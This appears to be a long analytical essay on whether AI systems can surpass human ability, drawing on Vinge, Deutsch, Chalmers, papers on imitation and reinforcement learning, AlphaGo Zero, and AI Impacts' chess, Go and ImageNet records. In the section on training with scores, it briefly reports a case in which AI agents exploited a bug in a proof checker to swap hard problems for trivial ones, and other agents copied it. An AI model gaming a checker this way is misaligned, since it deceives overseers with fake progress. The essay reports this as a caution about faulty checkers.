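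However, Vinge also observes that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can run "what if" scenarios in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. In Vinge's view, running such scenarios on much faster machines would be as radical a change as the one from animals to people. This makes a difference in speed sound much like a difference in kind. A defender of strong superhumanity could reply that humans gained the ability to run the scenarios at all, and that the speed came from this new ability.

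Vinge concedes that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before running it at high speed. A dog couldn't do that rewiring itself, but a fast human-like mind that could study and alter its own program might be able to, which would support Bostrom's claim about indirect reach. So the dog example may show that speed is different from quality, but it doesn't show that speed could never produce quality.

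### Deutsch's case that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the premise that some minds could be to humans as humans are to dogs. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that humans can explain anything that any mind can explain. In his view, one mind might exceed another in speed or memory, but not in any other way.

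In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, Deutsch presented the argument in two parts, one of which concerns hardware. The brain is Turing-complete, which means that with enough time and memory it could run any program that any computer can run. Hardware therefore limits people only in speed and memory, and people can extend both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

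The other part, about software, is whether there could be concepts that people are inherently unable to grasp. Deutsch responds to the idea that some concepts might need special hardware, as mathematical insight might need a particular part of the brain. He argues that any such part is itself a kind of computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, so a person who lacked the part could be given the device.

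If Deutsch is right, a system that matched the best human experts would need only more speed and memory to understand anything a superintelligence could, so quality superintelligence would not really be a separate form.

The hardware premise is widely accepted, at least as an idealisation, but it doesn't support such a strong conclusion by itself. Someone with enough paper could carry out a computer program by hand, one step at a time, without understanding what it was for. Intelligence also varies enormously among systems with the same theoretical computing ability, as the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *The Singularity: A Reply*, in response to a different argument. His examples range from mice to apes to ordinary people to Einstein. If the brains of mice and Einstein belong to the same class of computer, we can infer very little about what a mind will come to understand from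 its membership in that class.

Deutsch told Patel he guessed that an ape could be given a fully human intellect through intricate changes to its neurons. If so, an ape's hardware is good enough for quantum theory, yet no ape will ever arrive at quantum theory unaided. Human brains might likewise be able to run a better program, and so understand things that people never will on their own. Deutsch thinks not, because people are already "universal explainers", and the book tentatively assumes that this ability doesn't come in separate levels. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which facts about computers can't establish.

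Patel tried to test the claim by pointing to differences between people. In a national literacy survey, between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level and had trouble with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that if the problem affected 24 per cent of the population, it had to be one of software, meaning what people have learned and want to learn. He gave the example of an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, although nothing in the acquaintance's brain prevents it.

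Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that hardware matters. Deutsch replied that adults might treat such twins alike because of some trait that nobody has measured. This is possible, but such replies make the theory very hard to test, because a defender can blame any failure to understand something on missing knowledge or a lack of interest.

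Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects that natural selection designed humans to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But natural selection didn't design anyone to understand quantum theory either, and some people do. How brains evolved might explain why people find physics hard, but it doesn't show where their understanding must stop.

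Deutsch's claim is also about what people could do in principle. He accepts that some problems would take people longer than the age of the universe to compute. By this standard, an explanation that would take one person 10,000 years to work out is within human reach, but no human will live long enough to reach it. People might keep up by adding machine speed and memory to their brains, but this would be a milder version of matching a superintelligence by building one. A machine with enough extra speed and memory could therefore look just like Bostrom's quality superintelligence to people who lack them.

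### Extending the method that produced the first system

Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that machines will probably surpass people in intelligence, not only in speed. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. A system that only matched the best human experts would be AI but not AI+. Chalmers also stipulates that a system doesn't become more intelligent just by running faster.

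The argument has three premises: there will be AI, AI will soon lead to AI+, and AI+ will soon lead to AI++. "Soon" means within decades. Each premise assumes that no disaster, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle prevents the systems or their makers from using their abilities.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers argues that an extendible method will produce AI, that people will soon be able to extend it, and that extending it will produce AI+. The last two claims follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on whether the method that produces AI will be extendible.

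Some methods of producing human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that they can't easily be improved to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain. Chalmers thinks that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are more likely to be extendible, since people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm.

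Emulation could still help indirectly. Emulated researchers running on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might find an extendible method much sooner than ordinary researchers would. In this way, speed and number could produce quality, as Bostrom claims.

The best objection to this step is that a method might stop improving at about the human level. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that humans are at the upper limit of intelligence, or at a local peak with no easy path to anything higher. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently come close to the maximum. This is a good argument against a universal limit, but it doesn't rule out limits on particular methods. A method that only got better at reproducing human work might level off for the same reason as emulation.

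The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence will increase more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence will level off at about 21 per cent above its starting point.

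The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this possibility of shrinking gains. Chalmers replied that the argument defines each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal objection, but critics can still doubt that such generations will keep coming. Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument but offers some reasons for optimism. For example, the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person would design nothing important. One case is weak evidence, especially since Turing could build on a great deal of earlier mathematics. It also doesn't show that the effect would repeat over dozens of generations.

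Someone in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of the argument. If people could train a "superteacher", better at teaching than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect one. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains have limited capacity. The parody doesn't refute the original argument, because engineers can give a machine more capacity, but it does show that the proportionality thesis needs its own evidence.

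Chalmers adds that speed and number might come close to AI++ even if better algorithms run out. "The Singularity: A Reply" imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Chalmers puts it at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs. With the same number of minds, they would have to think about 158 million times faster. (Much of the real project consisted of building reactors and separating uranium, which faster thinking alone couldn't have done in a second.)

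Vinge would presumably say that a dog's mind running 158 million times faster would still not design a bomb. This is compatible with Chalmers's example, because Chalmers compares how much minds can achieve, while Vinge asks which ideas they can have.

### Which form each digital advantage supports

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones and that grow with more or faster computing. Most contribute to speed or number.

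| Advantage | What it makes possible | Form it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds | Speed, and collective when copies communicate |
| Internal processing speed | Taking more steps in a given time, or following more lines of thought at once | Speed for successive steps, collective for parallel ones |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more material in mind, and memorising large parts of the internet | Quality, if it allows new connections between ideas |
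| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running | Speed, and collective when the system runs on many machines |
| Lossless copying | Starting new instances that already have all of an older one's experience | Collective |
| Shared learning | Pooling the experience of many copies | Collective, and possibly quality over time |

According to Bostrom's list of hardware advantages, digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons and communicate with one another about two million times faster. A digital mind wouldn't necessarily think that much faster, since it might need far more steps for each thought.

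A larger memory is the most likely way for more computing to produce higher quality. A person who can keep only a few parts of a proof in mind may never notice that two distant parts contradict each other, however long they work. Wilks suggests that a system could be superintelligent because it had a very large memory and an efficient way of finding things in it. Wilks also argues that speed has little to do with intelligence, since enough parallel computing can always provide speed. That is true for pattern recognition, but not for tasks in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

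Shared learning could also raise quality. Each copy might know what a million copies had found out, which is more experience than any human expert has ever had. However, Genewein and colleagues note that recordings of what another agent saw and did may lack the causal information needed to learn how to make decisions. For example, a recording of a surgeon may not show what would have happened if the surgeon had cut elsewhere.

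High bandwidth could even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues discuss machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that because people can communicate only a tiny part of what they think, they have to build deep models of the world and compress what they know into abstractions. A machine that can transmit everything may have less need for abstractions and so may never learn to form them. Training on human data seems to give models some grasp of human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether this is enough.

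Another advantage on Bostrom's list is more directly relevant to quality, namely that researchers could edit a digital mind easily and without destroying the original. By copying the system as well, they could make a thousand slightly different versions, test them all and keep the best. They would need a reliable way to recognise a better mind, but they would not have to know in advance which change would work.

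### Two contrasting tasks

Suppose historians want to find every mention of a lost village in a million medieval charters, and an expert needs half an hour to read each one. The expert would need 500,000 hours, or 250 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A thousand copies of the expert could finish in 500 hours, and a million copies in half an hour. Each charter can be read on its own, so the copies hardly need to communicate. A more intelligent reader would add little, as long as the expert can recognise the village's name.

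Some problems depend on a single idea instead. For about two thousand years, mathematicians looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no general method exists. The proof required a very different approach, translating geometrical constructions into algebraic equations. A million copies of an ancient geometer who could never have had this idea could have kept drawing lines and circles forever without settling the question.

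If each attempt has an independent chance p of producing the necessary idea, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, a million attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of success, but if p is zero, no number of attempts will succeed. Real copies of one mind would do worse than this formula implies, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A more intelligent mind would have a higher p and might need only a few attempts.

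Wantzel had the same kind of brain as the Greek geometers but could draw on centuries of other people's algebra. This fits Deutsch's view that human-like minds have some chance of reaching any explanation once they have the right background knowledge. If Vinge is right, their chance of reaching some other ideas will always be zero. A group that has failed a million times can't tell from its failures alone whether its chance of success is zero or only very small.

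## Whether training on human work holds a system at human level

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, which is a simple reason to expect them to stop at about human level. Suppose people answer a certain physics question correctly 70 per cent of the time and make the same mistake the other 30 per cent. The best possible predictor would give the mistake a probability of 30 per cent, and training pushes a model towards that figure. A model that ruled the mistake out would be penalised heavily each time a writer made it. Better training therefore makes the model write more like people, including making their mistakes.

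The imitation ceiling is a proposed limit that would keep systems trained to imitate human work at human level. It resembles Chalmers's point that improving a brain emulation only makes it more faithful to the original brain. If this limit exists, imitation could produce an expert-level system, but a superhuman one would need another method.

### Why predicting people can be harder than being one

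In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), an essay about the family of language models behind ChatGPT, Yudkowsky argues that training on human text need not hold a model at human level, because predicting text may need abilities that writing it didn't. One of the essay's examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. Anyone can write the line "11,413, 101, 113" by multiplying 101 by 113, but a model that has seen only 11,413 must factor it to predict the rest, which is harder. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such models to manage this for large primes.

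More ordinary text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, so predicting it well requires some understanding of the subject being studied. News stories report events that perhaps nobody was clever enough to foresee. Some writers spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with a small, fixed amount of computation per word. The model must also predict the writing of chemists, lawyers and poets, and no single author could write as all of them.

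Even predicting mistakes can take more skill than making them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess which errors that person will make. She can play those errors accurately without being equally error-prone herself.

This is a good answer to the claim that training stops rewarding improvement at human level. It is much less useful for predicting what any particular model will learn, as some commenters on the essay pointed out. Training also rewards factorising enormous numbers, which models don't learn to do. One commenter added that people also face tasks they can't do perfectly, so a task's difficulty is a poor guide to the ability of whoever attempts it.

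A model also does not always write as well as it could. A model that can predict what both a professor and a confused student would write will continue the student's essay in a confused way. Getting better-than-human answers from it may require a different way of turning its predictions into answers.

### A majority vote inside one model

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the first formal account of when an imitator can beat the people it imitates. They imagine a group of experts, with each training example coming from one of them at random. The reward is any measure of how good an answer is. A model "transcends" its experts if its average reward on the test cases is higher than the best expert's:

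R(model) > max R(expert)

The imitation ceiling can be proved for a model that has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. Such a model reproduces the average of the experts' behaviour, so its reward is the average of their rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's reward.

Lowering a setting called temperature can let a model outperform the best expert it learned from. Before it produces a word or a chess move, a model gives every option a probability. At temperature 1, it picks each option as often as that probability implies. Lower temperatures favour the likelier options, and close to zero the model almost always picks the likeliest one. If each expert's choice is a vote, the likeliest option is the one with the most votes. Zhang and colleagues, who call outperforming the best expert "transcendence", proved that a low enough temperature produces it exactly when always choosing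 the likeliest option would beat that expert.

Suppose every expert finds the best of ten chess moves 40 per cent of the time and spreads the errors evenly over the other nine, so that each wrong move has a probability of about 6.7 per cent. A perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. Near temperature zero, it almost always chooses the most probable move, which is the best one.

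If the experts all make the same error the other 60 per cent of the time, that error is their most common move, so the low-temperature model always makes it and does much worse than the people it learned from. More generally, the method fails once more than two-thirds of the errors fall on one move, because experts then choose that move more than 40 per cent of the time, more often than the right one.

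Voting among one expert's repeated answers can improve on that expert, as long as the errors are random slips. Taking the imaginary bridge engineer's most frequent answer to each question would remove careless mistakes but no misconceptions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small models on text records of games from the website Lichess. The records included each game's moves and result, but not the rules, the board or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300 and a third on games by players up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

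At a temperature of 0.001, the models with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model with a cut-off of 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from.

Much of the gain came from a small number of positions. Compared with temperature 1, the low temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders, and that different players make different blunders.

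Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the failure at 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player with random noise added, but that a 1500 player is not a noisy 2000 player. In positions common enough to measure, players' choices did vary less as the cut-off rose. If this trend continues at higher ratings, voting will help the best experts least, because they share the errors they still make.

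The models that beat their teachers were also still far from master strength. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert. In the ten-move example, the experts already found the best move 40 per cent of the time, and a vote can't select a move that none of them plays.

### Choosing among experts and combining them

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this kind of voting "skill denoising" and add two other routes, "skill selection" and "skill generalisation". To test these routes, they kept the structure of a real database of facts but replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could have seen the facts before. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this invented world. Language models learned from the paragraphs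 and then answered questions.

In the denoising test, the experts made their errors independently. With 100 experts who each had 20 per cent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1 it did about as well as a single expert. Denoising needs many sources with unrelated errors, but people's errors are often related. For example, people who have never studied law tend to have the same wrong ideas about it.

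Selection can work even when people share errors, if those who understand a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly but only 10 per cent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse, so each averages 50 per cent over the two subjects. If each writes 90 per cent of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text exactly answers 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of questions on each subject correctly. The model doesn't need a low sampling temperature to do this. The theorem about the ceiling doesn't apply, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to write about everything.

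Abreu and colleagues split their invented world into 5,000 areas and gave each expert correct beliefs about only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. It fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they didn't understand. The assumption that people write mainly about what they know is more plausible for cryptography than for nutrition.

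Selection explains how a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law competently. This breadth is superhuman, but selection alone does not make the chatbot's knowledge of either subject deeper than a specialist's.

Generalisation concerns questions that no single expert can answer. One expert might know that Ada works for a certain company, and another that the company is based in a certain city, but neither could say where Ada's employer is based. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on such single facts, along with 80,000 worked examples combining two facts that the same expert knew. They then asked it to combine facts that different experts knew.

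The model got 34 per cent of these right, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing shortcuts. More varied wording in the paragraphs raised this to 37 per cent. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60 per cent right, although Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the task back into selection, since some expert knows each step. More examples of combined facts steadily improved the results, but any one expert can supply only a limited number of them.

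These scores are modest for a model that knew almost all of the single facts. The model was small, so larger ones might do better, although earlier work found that size helps little with this kind of question. Generalisation is the most interesting of the three routes for depth because it can produce an answer that none of the sources had.

Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had. The boundary between discovering something new and combining existing knowledge isn't sharp. Wantzel's proof about trisecting angles was a discovery, but it applied existing algebra to an old geometry problem.

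All three routes depend on text by people who are good at the task, and there is less of it near the top of the human range. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives this as a reason why AI might improve more slowly there. In a profession with a million members who all write the same amount, the best hundred would produce one page in 10,000. A model would have to learn from those few pages and recognise when to draw on them. The essay also gives a counterargument, that the distance from an expert to a genius is smaller than the distance from a child to an expert.

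### What changes when training uses a score

Sometimes there are almost no good human examples. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, studied robot tasks that remote operators completed in at most one attempt in ten, such as moving a plate of loose tomatoes. The trained robots succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Part of the gain came from software written by a coding agent, which corrected the operators' commands during data collection and the robots' own commands afterwards. The operators' low success rate was also mostly due to working by remote control, since most people can carry a plate of tomatoes by hand.

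A more general way to exceed human level is to train a system on a score instead of human examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used both. A neural network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games and started from the rules and random play.

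The system's training repeated one cycle. Given a position, the network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. A search program used those suggestions to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The system played complete games against itself this way, and the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the search program's choices and the winner, so the next search began with better suggestions.

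The network was therefore still imitating a player, but one slightly stronger than itself that improved whenever the network did. Genewein and colleagues describe the same process in AlphaZero, a later system that also learned chess and shogi, and suggest that language models could improve similarly by training on answers they had produced with extra computing time.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee and won 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games instead of self-play. That network was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professional players' moves but worse at playing Go. The comparison is a fairly direct test of whether imitating humans limits a system's skill, at least in a board game.

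Go is unusually well suited to this method. The rules alone determine an exact score, and a system that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Even when both sides play at random, one of them wins, so the system can learn from the first game.

### Whether scores give language models new abilities

Reinforcement learning makes language models better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities or makes a model use its existing ones more reliably.

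The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning does not give models new abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of several attempts was correct. The trained models did better when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

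For example, suppose the original model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent, and training raises the rate for A to 90 per cent but lowers the rate for B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B.

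Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' results, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. The original model had answered 25 of the hardest problems in one set, with at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The researchers concluded that current training mostly steers a model towards solutions it could already find, whereas Go programs discovered new strategies through training. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

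In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why a model may learn nothing from the hardest problems. A common training method compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores above the average of 1/8, and training makes that attempt more likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average of zero and the model gets no training signal. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because every game has a winner, whereas a model trying to prove a theorem can fail on every attempt.

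Their remedy was to find problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, show it a teacher model's worked solutions to a few of them, and then resume reinforcement learning. On average across several models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but not that training on scores alone can do so, since the teacher supplied some of the missing ideas.

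Another experiment provides some support for both sides. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose success rate on 120 competition problems rose from 10 to 19.3 per cent with reinforcement learning. They had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's word wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4 per cent of the text and recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained one usually did, recovered 35 per cent.

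So the original model could carry out nearly all of the reasoning once something else made a few decisions that it was unlikely to make itself. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* also tested a method that favours the original model's likelier solutions, much as a low temperature favours likelier words. The method gave no consistent improvement on these problems, which suggests that the training had done more than denoise.

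Studies of whether models learn to combine skills also conflict. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved individual mathematical skills, but models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning strengthened a model's ability to chain steps together only if earlier training had included some examples of chaining. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier study, in which models did learn to combine skills they already had.

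*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making simple steps more reliable can create new abilities. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the model will solve it 36 per cent of the time. Before training, 256 attempts would almost certainly have produced no solution, though one could say the ability was already there. Part of the dispute is therefore about how often a model must succeed to count as having an ability.

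Most of these experiments used small models and fairly short training. At the leading laboratories, according to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as the initial text prediction, or more. So results from a model with 4 billion parameters may not apply to those laboratories' systems. In 2026, AI systems solved open mathematical problems, which shows that the whole training process can lead to answers no person had found, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed.

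Training on scores is also limited by the quality of the checker that assigns them. *SARL* (2026) describes the need for automatic checks as a bottleneck. If human experts do the scoring instead, their judgment may limit how good the system can become.

A faulty checker can be worse than no checker. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they could not stop the cheating. A system trained on scores from this checker would get better at exploiting the bug, and its rising score would look like progress in mathematics.

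### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues also discuss a deeper possible limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, hypothesizes that systems trained mainly on human writing can't get beyond the concepts people already have. People formed concepts such as force by observing the world, and tested them against it over a long time. Language models get these concepts ready-made from text. Lerchner argues that computation can't discover new concepts without "an experiencing agent" to connect symbols with physical reality.

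The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

A model trained only on what was known in Newton's time would probably fail to produce general relativity, but this is weaker evidence of a human-level limit than it seems, because no person of that period could have produced it either. General relativity came more than two centuries after Newton's *Principia*, and physicists had many new observations by then. The imagined model has neither those observations nor any means of making them, so it could fail for lack of data as easily as from an inability to form concepts.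 A fairer test would give many such models telescopes and a few centuries of thinking time.

AlphaGo Zero is a possible counterexample to the hypothesis, since it developed patterns of play that nobody had taught it. Genewein and colleagues themselves mention FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test scores them. These systems have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms. A defender of the barrier can reply that people had already turned these problems into symbols and supplied the scoring, whereas nature doesn't come with a ready-made symbolic description or set of rules.

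Genewein and colleagues say that the barrier, if real, could hold any single AI instance at AGI level, by which they mean roughly the median human. Any superhuman performance would come from speed and memory. The median seems too low a cap. A model that had learned every existing concept could still match the best experts wherever those concepts were enough, so the cap would be closer to the limit of current human understanding.

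Genewein and colleagues reply to this hypothesis by arguing that collectives could still pass human level. Even if no instance were a genius, millions of them could divide up a problem and work on it much faster than people do. This is convincing for problems that existing ideas can solve, of which there may be a great many, but less so for a problem that needs a new concept. A million instances might do no better on such a problem than the million copies of the ancient geometer.

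They also suggest building systems that form concepts directly from sensor data and test them by acting in the world. This would address the barrier itself but tie progress to the pace of physical experiments.

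## Fields in which machines have passed the best people

If human level were a natural stopping point, machines' progress at a task should have stopped or slowed once they reached it. A few fields have good enough records to check this. The research group AI Impacts has used them to estimate how long machines took to go from matching a human beginner to matching the best person. Each estimate requires a scale, the beginner's and best person's scores on it, and the years in which machines reached those scores.

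### Decades for board games, three years for images

Chess has the best records, thanks to Elo ratings, which are numbers based on players' results against one another. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76 per cent.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts human chess ratings between about 800, for a beginner, and 2882, Magnus Carlsen's record. The first complete chess program appeared around 1957 and apparently played at about beginner level, although this rating comes from a book that gives no source. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above the highest human rating up to then, Kasparov's 2851. Crossing the human range therefore took about 49 years.

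Counting only up to Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would shorten this period to 40 years, but a player can win one match without being stronger overall. Even Rybka was only slightly stronger than the best human players, since a rating lead of 51 points gives an expected score of 57 per cent.

By July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, which gives it an expected score of 98 per cent against Carlsen at his peak. Programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. These rates are rough, because the earliest rating is doubtful and people and programs have separate rating lists, but they show no slowdown near human level. Most of these programs relied more on searching through possible moves than on copying people's games, so the imitation ceiling would not have applied to them.

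Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beating the best human players, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). They were better than human beginners by 1987, though this date relies on informed guesses because early programs rarely played in human tournaments. The period ends in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match.

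Three games are a small sample, so Grace adds an indirect argument. A version released that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which is equivalent to a lead of about 363 Elo points. The October version must have been stronger than Ke if the May version could win more than 11 per cent of its games against him, because the May version would then have been less than 363 points behind him. This is a very safe assumption, since the May version had just won the match.

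Progress was much faster in image classification. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and in its best-known test a program gets five guesses at each picture's category. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without training tried the test and got between 11 and 26 per cent wrong, with a median of 19. The standard for trained people was 5.1 per cent wrong, set by the better of two people who had practised on the categories. The program AlexNet passed the untrained median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, and by 2015 another program had passed the trained standard with 4.5 per cent.

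The human standard here is much weaker than in chess. Nobody competes at classifying ImageNet pictures, so a talented person who trained for years might do a lot better than the person tested here. That person classified only 1,500 pictures, so the measured human error rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, roughly the size of the program's lead. The 2015 program had reached the level of a trained person, but the evidence that it was superhuman is weak.

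AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds draughts to these cases, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent review of five skills, adds a form of poker.

| Task | Lower end | Upper end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 |
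| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Top human level, 2017 | Over 30 |
| Limit Texas hold 'em poker | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

### Whether the human range is narrow

Some writers expect machines to pass quickly from the weakest human level to the strongest. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued that a village idiot and Einstein are very close in intelligence, with other animals far below. Human brains are nearly identical compared with all the brains that could exist, so little engineering might be needed to get from one person's level to another's. On this view, machines would reach expert level and superhuman performance at almost the same time.

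Board games are evidence that machines can take a long time to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best player. Chess programs were about as strong as a human beginner as soon as they could play a complete game, but they took another half century to pass the best player. AI Impacts also points to large differences among people in the same field. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Some of these differences presumably reflect practice rather than general ability.

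ImageNet fits Yudkowsky's picture better. Machines needed more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. This may be because everyone spends a lifetime learning to recognise objects, so even an untrained adult is close to the best human performance. Hardly anyone has spent a lifetime on chess, and beginners play terribly. If this is right, the range of human ability is narrow for skills that everyone has and wide for those that take years of study. Most of the professions that matter in forecasts take years of study.

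However, AI Impacts warns against inferring much from the variation in human ability. Each generation is born with new harmful mutations, and if some of them affect the brain, people will differ in ability regardless of how hard it is to improve on a brain. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it.

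The time machines took to cross the range of human skill in chess may also be a poor guide to general systems. AI Impacts notes that most of its cases are board games. Calendar time also depends on how fast developers add computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, while the largest AI training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. If crossing some range takes a million times more computing power, it would take 34 years at the first rate and ten at the second.

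A general system also has no single range of performance to cross. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a common linear model that ranks intelligences in a single order, with humans as the benchmark. Chess ratings come close to such an order for one game, but a language model's skills improve unevenly. Its transition time depends mostly on the skill that improves most slowly, which can't be predicted from the chess record.

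### Scales that stop at human level

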